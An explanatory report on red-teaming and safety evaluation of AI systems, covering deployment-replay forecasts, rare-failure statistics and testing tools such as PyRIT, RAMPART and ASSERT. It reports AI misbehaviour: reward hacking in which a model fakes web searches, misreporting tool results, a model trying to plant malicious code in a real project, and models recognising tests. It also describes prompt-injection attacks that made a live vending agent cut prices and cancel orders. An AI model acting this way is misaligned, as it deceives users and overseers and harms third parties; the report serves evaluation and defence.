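| Decide which findings matter | The developer's responsible-AI staff |

In a trial, 71 people tested the assistant both with and without this help. With it, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. Interviews alone couldn't have provided such direct evidence that the help changed what people achieved. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and auditors frequently accepted the model's verdicts and draft reports with little change. A company could therefore record a judgement as human when a person had done little more than approve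 the model's verdict.

The researchers also showed the results to four responsible-AI practitioners, who wanted more than a summary of failures. They wanted to know what the auditors had covered and how the auditors had reached each finding, and they needed to repeat successful attacks after a repair. They also regarded the auditing models as systems that someone has to test and maintain. Four people can't represent the industry, but their requests match problems in the other accounts.

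### From a finding to a stored test

Suppose a tester at the railway company plays a bereaved customer, and the assistant promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. Another team defines a false promise and runs 200 conversations with customers who are grieving, ill or stranded. The assistant makes a false promise in 14 of them, or 7%. The product team changes the assistant's instructions, and the rate falls to 1% in a second run. The company then adds the original conversation and some of the new ones to the test suite it runs before every release.

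Microsoft divides the work in a similar way. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 company feature, Ray writes that the measurement team assesses issues from the red team before other groups deal with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the red team's job is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Microsoft also uses red-team findings to update its understanding of which risks matter for which products. The company has tools such as ASSERT and RAMPART that can run the same checks repeatedly, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings became permanent tests.

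The measurement team may receive very little to work with. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a single harmful response doesn't show why it happened or which other prompts would cause it. Ordinary security flaws are easier to hand over to developers than a chatbot's bad responses to grief, which can't be fixed by replacing a component. When the red team found that a video tool relied on an outdated component with a known weakness, the product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

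A team that starts red-teaming a few days before launch may have one alarming transcript and no time to measure how common the failure is or to test a repair properly. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair because a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 models. Ren and colleagues want red-teaming to begin early in development, when changes cost less and testers are less likely to seem like a threat to the launch.

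Responsibility can be unclear whether finding and fixing failures is the job of one team or two. With two teams, a failure can remain unfixed because the people who found it can't change the product. In several of the organisations Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and proposed fixes. This avoids a handoff, but one interviewee warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers already expect them. In either arrangement, someone also has to maintain the stored test when the policy or the product changes.

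Context can be lost at every step. If the railway company stored only the bereaved customer's last message, the test might omit the earlier messages that led the assistant to make its promise. Practitioners in the auditing study asked for complete, repeatable attacks for much the same reason. Three of the 11 participants in Deng and colleagues' study wanted the tool to include difficult cases their companies had already collected from past incidents, which suggests that such records don't always reach the people writing new attacks.

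Some managers also discourage testers from repeating old attacks. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees was told to use his imagination, because the engineers would already have blocked any method documented online. Repeating those attacks as a regression test would check whether the engineers had blocked them.

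## Whether pre-release results match behaviour after release

A stored test can show that an old failure has returned, but not how often customers will run into failures. To estimate that, a developer needs tests that resemble real use and a way to compare their results with what happens after release.

### Why an attack success rate is not a forecast

The number of failures in real use depends on both what people send the system and how it responds. In the railway company's suite, the assistant revealed the staff code in response to 3% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary questions (three of 600). If customers sent 100,000 messages in the first month, including 100 attacks like those in the suite, the attacks would cause about three leaks and the ordinary questions about 500. A manager who applied the 3% rate to every message would expect 3,000 leaks. If someone then posted a reliable attack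 online and 1,000 customers copied it, the number of leaks would roughly triple even though the assistant had not changed.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report GPT-5.4's failure rates on the difficult conversations in OpenAI's benchmarks and in a sample of real ChatGPT replies after release, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
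|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For harassment, the benchmark violation rate is about 330 times the rate in real use. The ratio is about 1,200 for graphic violence and about 60 for sexual content, so no single factor can convert benchmark rates into real ones. Sexual content was the most common violation in real use but the third most common in the tests. None of the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed on extremism when tested with the difficult prompts, but all four produced some extremist content in real use.

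OpenAI's hallucination tests use prompts that models are likely to get wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't reflect ordinary use. Tests can also mislead about whether a model has improved or got worse. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm with simulated users, but not with real users.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating ordinary failure rates. The company takes conversations people have had with an older model and has the new model write the next reply.

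First, software draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT messages from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It removes account identifiers and other identifying information. It also deletes the old model's reply to each sampled message and everything after that reply.

The new model then answers. For example, a user might have spent four messages planning a leaving party and then asked for a rude poem about the colleague who is leaving. The old model wrote a gentle poem, but the new model, given the same conversation, might write a cruel one.

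An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track. The researchers add any they find to their list, finalize the grader's instructions for each kind, and grade the replies. The estimate is the share of replies that the grader flags. If it flagged 43 of 500,000 replies as harassment, the estimated rate would be 8.6 per 100,000.

If OpenAI releases the model, it can run the same grader on real replies and compare the resulting rate with the pre-release estimate. Unlike an attack success rate, the estimate is a forecast, so this comparison can show that it was wrong.

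For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had Sol respond in conversations from the period when GPT-5.5 was in use, and estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. This estimate counts what the model writes before the live product's filters can block it. OpenAI's graders and methods change between system cards, so the drop from GPT-5.4's 63.4 is not evidence of a sevenfold improvement.

OpenAI predicted about the same overall rate of violations as for GPT-5.5, with two statistically significant changes. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company used a lenient significance test, with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in each category and no correction for testing several categories. With ten categories, such a test would produce about one false alarm on average even if no rates had changed.

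The card also gives a median error of 1.2 times, which would turn a real rate of 10 per 100,000 into an estimate of 12 or 8.3. OpenAI obtained this figure by replaying GPT-5.5 in GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's real rates. This shows that the replay imitates the live product fairly well, but it does not test the forecast for GPT-5.6, which also depends on what users will ask a model they haven't yet tried.

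### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues ran that harder test on GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by replaying conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use, then graded about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They registered a first set of forecasts just before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, so those forecasts were not made entirely before release.

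The table shows some of the best and worst, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
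| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reported a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. The first forecast predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, while the last was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction.

The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One converted scores on difficult prompts into predicted real rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates for six of the nine kinds of content where this conversion was possible. That result is tentative because the researchers corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

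The other method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2, and on average the simulation was no more accurate than this. The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This pattern is encouraging because a forecast is most useful when something is about to change, but a developer can't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

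The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the difficult prompts did. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so for 7.

### Failures that appeared after release

The behaviour in the table's last row first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what the developer intended. A user could wrongly believe that the model had looked something up.

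GPT-5.1 misused its browser, a behaviour OpenAI was not tracking when it released the model. Tests for invented facts or harmful content would not have been designed to detect it. Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated search found the problem. They conclude that they would have caught it before release, but describe this as limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the behaviour when they ran the search.

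The forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that a failure's frequency was hard to predict even when the failure was already known. The researchers attribute most of the forecast's error to differences between the replay and the live product, which is plausible because the behaviour depends on a working browser.

OpenAI already had tests for sexual content, and both the difficult prompts and the simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less of it than GPT-5.1. Instead, the rate rose from 53.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2. The simulation, which used conversations from GPT-5.1's time, had predicted 37.8. A later replay, apparently using conversations from GPT-5.2's time, gave 100.3. The requests to GPT-5.2 may therefore have differed from those in the older conversations.

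### What the replay leaves out

A replay can only represent the conversations it draws on. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI excluded conversations containing images or other media. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. People may well use temporary chats for subjects they don't want stored, which could include some of the riskiest. The estimates also give little information about applications that other companies build on the model, which have their own instructions and users.

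Old conversations can't contain requests that only a new model makes possible. If a new version can book flights, nobody will have asked the old one to change a stranger's booking. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, because behaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

The simulation also stops after the new model writes one reply, so it misses cases where an answer slightly worse than the old model's can lead the user to push further and get something much worse. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. The grader's false alarms also matter more when violations are this rare.

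Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, and records of past tool use. They tested the method on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

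Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. Estimates from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, where guessing would give 50%. These estimates are rough, but independent testers can use them to check a developer's claims.

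### An attack that worked on a live machine

Someone looking for a weakness doesn't need to know how common it is. They only need an attack developed on a copy to work on the real system. OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red's attacks would transfer in this way to an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely resembled the live one. GPT-Red could attack the simulated agent, watch which tools it used, and revise the attack. It then used the resulting attack on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest allowed. It also ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and it cancelled another customer's order.

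OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. The case is strong evidence that an attack found in a simulation can work outside it, because the prices and orders were real. But it involves only one agent, and GPT-Red had a close copy of the machine to practise on. An attacker with access only to the machine itself would have a harder time. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks worked on the copy but failed on the machine, so the case can't be used to estimate how often simulated attacks work on real systems.

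### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Some failures are so rare that even a perfectly realistic test will probably miss them. Suppose a company tests 3,000 independent, representative conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)^3,000.

A company might run 3,000 independent test conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but it can't rule out a much lower rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a million conversations would include about 1,000 failures.

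The same calculation gives a handy rule for any large test without failures:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, a company would need to run about 300,000 tests without seeing it. At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a sample of 3,000 replies would contain no violations about 77% of the time.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent of each other and representative of use after release. Rewordings of the same question are not independent, and tests on English conversations, however many, cannot put an upper limit on the failure rate in Welsh.

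Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for failures nobody had thought of. They assumed their search would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 conversations, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. The search found none, so they concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 29 of every million replies. This conclusion depends on the search being as thorough as they assumed. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

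Even a one-in-a-million failure matters for a popular product. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with that failure rate and a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful reply every day. Their method estimates such rates with fewer samples by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They collect replies from the copy and weight each one by how likely the original would be to write it:

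weight = probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe copy.

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated failure rate is then (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 0.01%. Finding one failure by testing the original directly would take 10,000 replies on average. In the researchers' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But each estimate applies to one exact prompt, and they found that harmless rewording could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude.

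Developers also need to know how a model will respond to prompts they haven't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to predict the worst result in a much larger set. They first estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and larger sets tend to contain queries with even higher ones.

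The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. For example, suppose the worst query in a typical set of 100 succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a set of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ten times as many queries has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 tries, far more often than any query in the set of 1,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in their test set.

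One test of this kind of forecasting used requests, written by a language model, for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true risk of one in 100, but such a forecast is still much more informative than a report of no failures.

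Jones and colleagues assumed that the large set contained the same kind of queries as the small one. They did not study what happens when attackers change their approach or customers find new uses for a product. Their largest tests were up to 1,000 times the size of the small ones, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

### Models that suspect a test

Using test results to predict how a model will behave after release assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use.

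The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI ran one of its tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The test examined alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise.

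A model that suspects a test may dismiss the idea or act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. But there are few runs in which the model had no such suspicion. If a tester ran 1,000 scenarios without a failure and trusted only the 4% with no written suspicion, 40 runs would remain, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from about 0.3% to about 7%. Those 40 runs might also be unreliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

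Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the results better or worse.

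Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used simulations to recreate the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

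Newer Claude models behaved better in this scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Models' ability to recognise tests is probably less of a problem for ordinary content tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests, but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The conventional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and difficult questions, but none was a standard test for harmful content. They often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

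Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, in 0.018% of real conversations, and never in the capability tests. A content test built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, should contain few clues that it is a test. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions with no earlier conversation is easier to recognise as one.

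The effect also depends on the kind of failure. A model that suspects a test can refuse a harmful request or ignore a planted instruction that it would otherwise follow, so the measured failure rate would be too low. Suspecting a test can't help it recall a fact it never learned, though it might check its answer more carefully or decline to guess. A developer could measure the effect by sending the same requests in an obvious test format and inside real conversations, then comparing the failure rates.

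## Testing tools offered to application developers

OpenAI can replay ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave in ChatGPT, but many other companies build the same model into their own products. Their instructions, documents, tools and filters all affect how the model behaves. Suppose the railway company connects its ticket assistant to customers' emails and a refund system. An attacker can now plant instructions in an email, and a successful attack can cost the company money. The model's maker has not tested that combination, so the railway company has to test it.

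Microsoft also tells customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, to run their own safety evaluations, whether or not Microsoft has evaluated the model. It has evaluated the models it sells directly through its Azure cloud service, but not the others on offer, such as Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face library.

### One application on three models

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025), a developer at Microsoft, tested a sample application that answers questions about the products of a fictional outdoor shop. Fox used Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which sends hostile questions to an application and grades the answers. Fox ran the application on three different models and reported success rates per attempt.

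| Model | Where it ran | Content filter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Azure | Yes | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer | No | 2% |
| Hermes 3 3B | Ollama | No | 12.5% |

The scans compare three whole set-ups, not just the models in them. Azure's filter checks both the question and the answer, and it stopped many of the attacks. Fox expected GPT-4o mini to score 0% without the filter too, but didn't test this. A developer who moved the application from Azure to a local model would also lose the filter.

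The samples are also small. Hermes failed on 7 of 56 attacks, so its true failure rate on attacks of this kind could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. If the Llama scan was the same size, its 2% failure rate represents a single failed response. One of Hermes's seven failures is doubtful. The attack was a request for instructions on making a gun from carbon fibre, and the application recommended a GPS navigator, adding that it wasn't suitable for making a gun. The grader counted this as a successful attack.

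Even so, the scan found a problem that a test of the model alone would have missed. Hermes tried to work the shop's products into its harmful answers. When asked about explosives, it described a bag for carrying the ingredients as if the shop sold it. The answer was of little use to a criminal, but a real shop would not want its name on it.

### From PyRIT to a scanning service

The AI Red Teaming Agent uses attack methods from PyRIT, the toolkit that Microsoft's red team built for its own work. Anyone can use and modify PyRIT for free under the MIT licence. Version 1.0 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and the current version on Microsoft's *PyRIT* package page is 1.2.1. Testers can run prepared scans from the command line, explore a target by hand in a browser, or build new attacks in Python. They can connect PyRIT to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google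 and others, or to a finished application through its web interface.

A team that builds its own tests with PyRIT has to choose the attacks, set up the graders and interpret the results. The AI Red Teaming Agent does more of this work, and Foundry customers can run it without writing code. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview of the agent that April.

A scan starts with a set of hostile requests for each kind of risk, such as violence or self-harm. The software can send them as they are or disguise them, for example by reversing the letters, using a cipher or rephrasing the question in the past tense. It can also spread an attack over several messages. A model then grades each exchange, and a scorecard shows the attack success rate for each risk and type of attack.

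Microsoft's note on Foundry's safety evaluations describes using one version of GPT-4o as the attacker and another as the grader. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved much since then. A low success rate for this attacker is therefore weak evidence that an application would resist a better one.

According to the note, the tests for hateful content include some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but none defined by religion, disability or sexuality. A charity for disabled people would therefore have to write its own tests for the abuse its users are most likely to face. Microsoft compared the grader's labels with human labels on 500 English texts for each risk, and found closer agreement on self-harm and sexual content than on violence and hate.

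In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) added tests for agents. The test for leaks of private data gives the agent simulated tools that hold invented records. A program searches the agent's output for anything formatted like private data, such as a bank account number. The program doesn't check whether the number is real, so an agent that makes one up for a training leaflet can fail.

To test for forbidden actions, the developer first confirms a list of actions the agent must never take or must get approval for. The software then writes attacks aimed at the agent's tools. Further tests check whether the agent sticks to its task and follows its rules. The software can also hide the attacks in simulated emails and documents to test for indirect injection.

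Microsoft's documentation at the end of 2025 described many limits on these agent tests. The tests for data leaks and forbidden actions used only single messages in English. The service could test only certain agents hosted on Foundry, and only their use of Azure's tools, so it did not cover web browsing or functions written by the developer. The simulated tools could supply data but not imitate an action such as paying a refund. The runs simulated only attackers, so a team had to test separately how its agent treated ordinary customers.

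In mid-2026, Microsoft still warned that preview features come without a service guarantee and advised against using them for production workloads. It also told customers to review results for false alarms before acting on them.

Foundry's evaluation and tracing features are further along. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced that they had reached general availability that spring. Simulated users were still in preview, as was a feature that turns records of live use into test sets. With that feature, a company could base its tests on its own customers' requests, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT conversations.

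### Turning findings into tests with RAMPART

In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free framework for testing agents while engineers are still building them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that the company had already used it internally. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that lessons from red-teaming tend to stay in the report on a single product, although the same attack will often work on another product with small changes. RAMPART lets engineers store such attacks as regression tests.

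Suppose the railway company's red team finds that a planted email can make the assistant pay a refund. An engineer writes a short adapter that connects RAMPART to the assistant, then writes a test in pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. The test plants the email, prompts the assistant to summarise the inbox, and checks whether the assistant called the refund tool. If a later change to the assistant's instructions makes the attack work again, the test fails and can block the change.

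RAMPART's built-in checks examine which tools the agent called, the side effects that followed and the text of its reply. Engineers can combine them, for example to fail the agent only if it called the refund tool and money moved. Microsoft's *Overview* of the framework distinguishes attacks, which test for bad behaviour, from probes, which test for good behaviour. The same check can be used in both. A call to the refund tool is a failure when a planted email caused it and a success when a customer was owed the money, so engineers can also test for over-refusal.

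The framework is at an early stage. Microsoft's *RAMPART* package page lists only one release, version 0.1.0. The framework includes only one type of attack, indirect prompt injection, but engineers can add others.

### How much an 80% pass rule proves

An agent may resist an attack on one run and fall for it on the next, so RAMPART can repeat a test. In the launch announcement, Microsoft gives the example of a rule that an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, an agent would need at least eight safe ones. If each run is independent and has probability p of being safe, the chance of passing is:

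45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten safe runs. An agent that is safe 80% of the time passes about 68% of the time, and one that is safe half the time passes about 5% of the time.

The released software is stricter than this rule. In the code published in Microsoft's *API Reference*, a single unsafe run fails the whole group, whatever the threshold. With the threshold at 80%, a group with eight safe runs and two that crashed would pass, but a group with nine safe runs and one unsafe run would fail. The threshold therefore only limits how many runs can end without a clear verdict. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* guide presents the threshold as an acceptable pass rate, since perfect consistency may be unrealistic, but then adds that any unsafe result fails the group.

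The table compares the two rules, assuming that every run gets a clear verdict.

| How often the agent is safe | Passes 80% rule, 10 runs | Passes 80% rule, 100 runs | Passes with no unsafe runs allowed, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | almost never | 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 2% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | almost always | almost always | 90% |

Under the 80% rule, more runs make it easier to tell agents that meet the threshold from agents that fall below it. With ten runs, an agent that is safe 70% of the time still has a good chance of passing, but with 100 runs it almost always fails. More runs don't help with an agent that is safe exactly 80% of the time, which passes slightly more than half the time even with 100 runs.

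When no unsafe runs are allowed, more runs make the test harder to pass. An agent that is safe 99% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a test with ten runs, but only a 37% chance with 100 runs. Using many runs helps find rare failures before a release, but is awkward for a check on every code change. If a company had 20 such tests with ten runs each, at least one would fail about 87% of the time, even if the agent had not become worse. Engineers who see constant failures may start to ignore them. The company could instead do a few runs after each change and several hundred before a release.

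Ten safe runs in a row are weak evidence of safety, since the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). A standard of 80% would be very low for an action such as paying a refund, because an attacker can send more emails.

### Writing tests from requirements

RAMPART's tests start from a known attack or a scenario an engineer has thought of. ASSERT, which Microsoft released in June 2026 under the MIT licence, starts from a written description of how the application should behave.

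Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how ASSERT works. A model first turns the description into a list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which people can correct. The software then generates ordinary and hostile conversations, varying features the developer chooses, such as the type of user or the tools available. It runs them on the application and records each tool call, each intermediate step and the final reply. Finally, a model grades each record, citing the requirement and the action that led to the verdict. Developers can run ASSERT on their own computers with a wide range of models and agent frameworks, according to responsibleai's *ASSERT* project page on GitHub.

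Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank customers. The agent had to verify authorisation before reading or changing the data of certain sensitive customers. It had a working check for deposit accounts, but the developers later added loans, brokerage and client records without connecting them to the check. ASSERT exposed the gap by generating conversations about all these services.

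On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the agent broke the rule 8% of the time. Stricter instructions reduced this to 6%, and a rule in code that covered every service reduced it to 0%. If these are shares of all 72 prompts, the agent failed about six, four and zero times, so the stricter instructions may have made no real difference.

The second problem was users who claimed authority that they didn't have. Microsoft tested two repairs on 120 new cases. One gave the agent stricter instructions, and the other added a separate classifier to detect these false claims. Both stopped every violation, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter instructions, for example by refusing them, compared with 27% both with the classifier and before the repairs. A team that counted only violations would have rated the two repairs as equally good. Microsoft built the agent, the tests and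 the repairs, and presents the figures as an illustration, not as evidence of how often real agents fail.

In internal trials on five kinds of behaviour, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a simpler method of generating tests. It also produced about half as many test cases in which every model behaved the same way. In a separate study, the model graders usually agreed with people 80% to 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. These are raw agreement rates, which chance can inflate.

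Microsoft warns that vague requirements still produce vague tests and that invented conversations can miss failures that occur only in live use. If the railway company wrote only that its assistant should be "fair about refunds", the software would have to infer what that meant. A rule that the assistant may refund up to £50 without approval would produce much more useful tests.

### Checking answers against documents

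To detect hallucination, Foundry has evaluators that compare an application's answers with the documents it used. According to Microsoft, the standard Groundedness evaluator uses a model to score each answer from 1 to 5. A second version, Groundedness Pro, is in preview.

The developer chooses the model that acts as the standard grader, but Microsoft says Groundedness Pro doesn't require the developer to choose one. A company that changes its grader should rescore its old answers before comparing them with new ones.

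A separate completeness evaluator measures whether an answer leaves out something important. Suppose a museum's leaflet says the museum closes at five and is shut on Mondays. If a visitor asks about opening hours on a Monday and the assistant replies only that the museum closes at five, the answer is grounded but misleading. The completeness evaluator could catch this, but only if the developer has supplied an expected answer that mentions the Monday closure.

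### Tools from other companies

One of the best-known alternatives to Microsoft's tools is garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to a company that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants to test it on hardware it already owns. Another alternative is Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns. Its users list the tests and the target in a configuration file, so they can repeat the scan later.

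Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, say that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo still require considerable work from the tester. Their company, Dreadnode, sells a competing product, in which testers describe their goals in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses and runs the attacks. The table compares the main tools.

| Tool | What it tests | How it grades | Who can run it |
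|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Safety and security of models and applications | Models, filtering services or the tester's own rules | Anyone, though custom tests need Python |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Harmful content, copied material, insecure code and some agent risks | Mainly models, with pattern matching for leaked data | Foundry customers, with or without code |
| RAMPART | Agents, mainly against indirect injection | Checks on tool calls, side effects and text | Engineers who write Python tests |
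| ASSERT | Whatever the written requirements describe | A model that reads the full record | Anyone with access to a suitable model |
| garak | Jailbreaks, injection, bias and hallucination, among others | A set of detectors | Anyone comfortable with the command line |
| Promptfoo | The risks chosen in the configuration file | Automated graders | Anyone who can write the file |
| Dreadnode's agent | Language models, agents and older kinds of machine learning | Mainly models, with human review | Dreadnode's users, without code |

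Meta's main contributions are CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models, and Llama Guard, a model that developers can use as a filter or grader. Google and Amazon offer evaluation services on their cloud platforms. These services can use a model to grade whether responses are safe and whether the source documents support them.

Several of these companies also sell the models that their tools test, which gives them a reason to prefer flattering results. Developers have to trust the provider more with a hosted service than with an open-source tool, which lets them read and change the attacks and grading rules and run the same tests on a competitor's model.

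### Trials of the tools

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman and colleagues compared the scanners garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard, and found serious problems with how reliably they recognised successful attacks. All four tools have since changed too much for the comparison to help developers choose between them, but the weakness it identified still affects automated graders.

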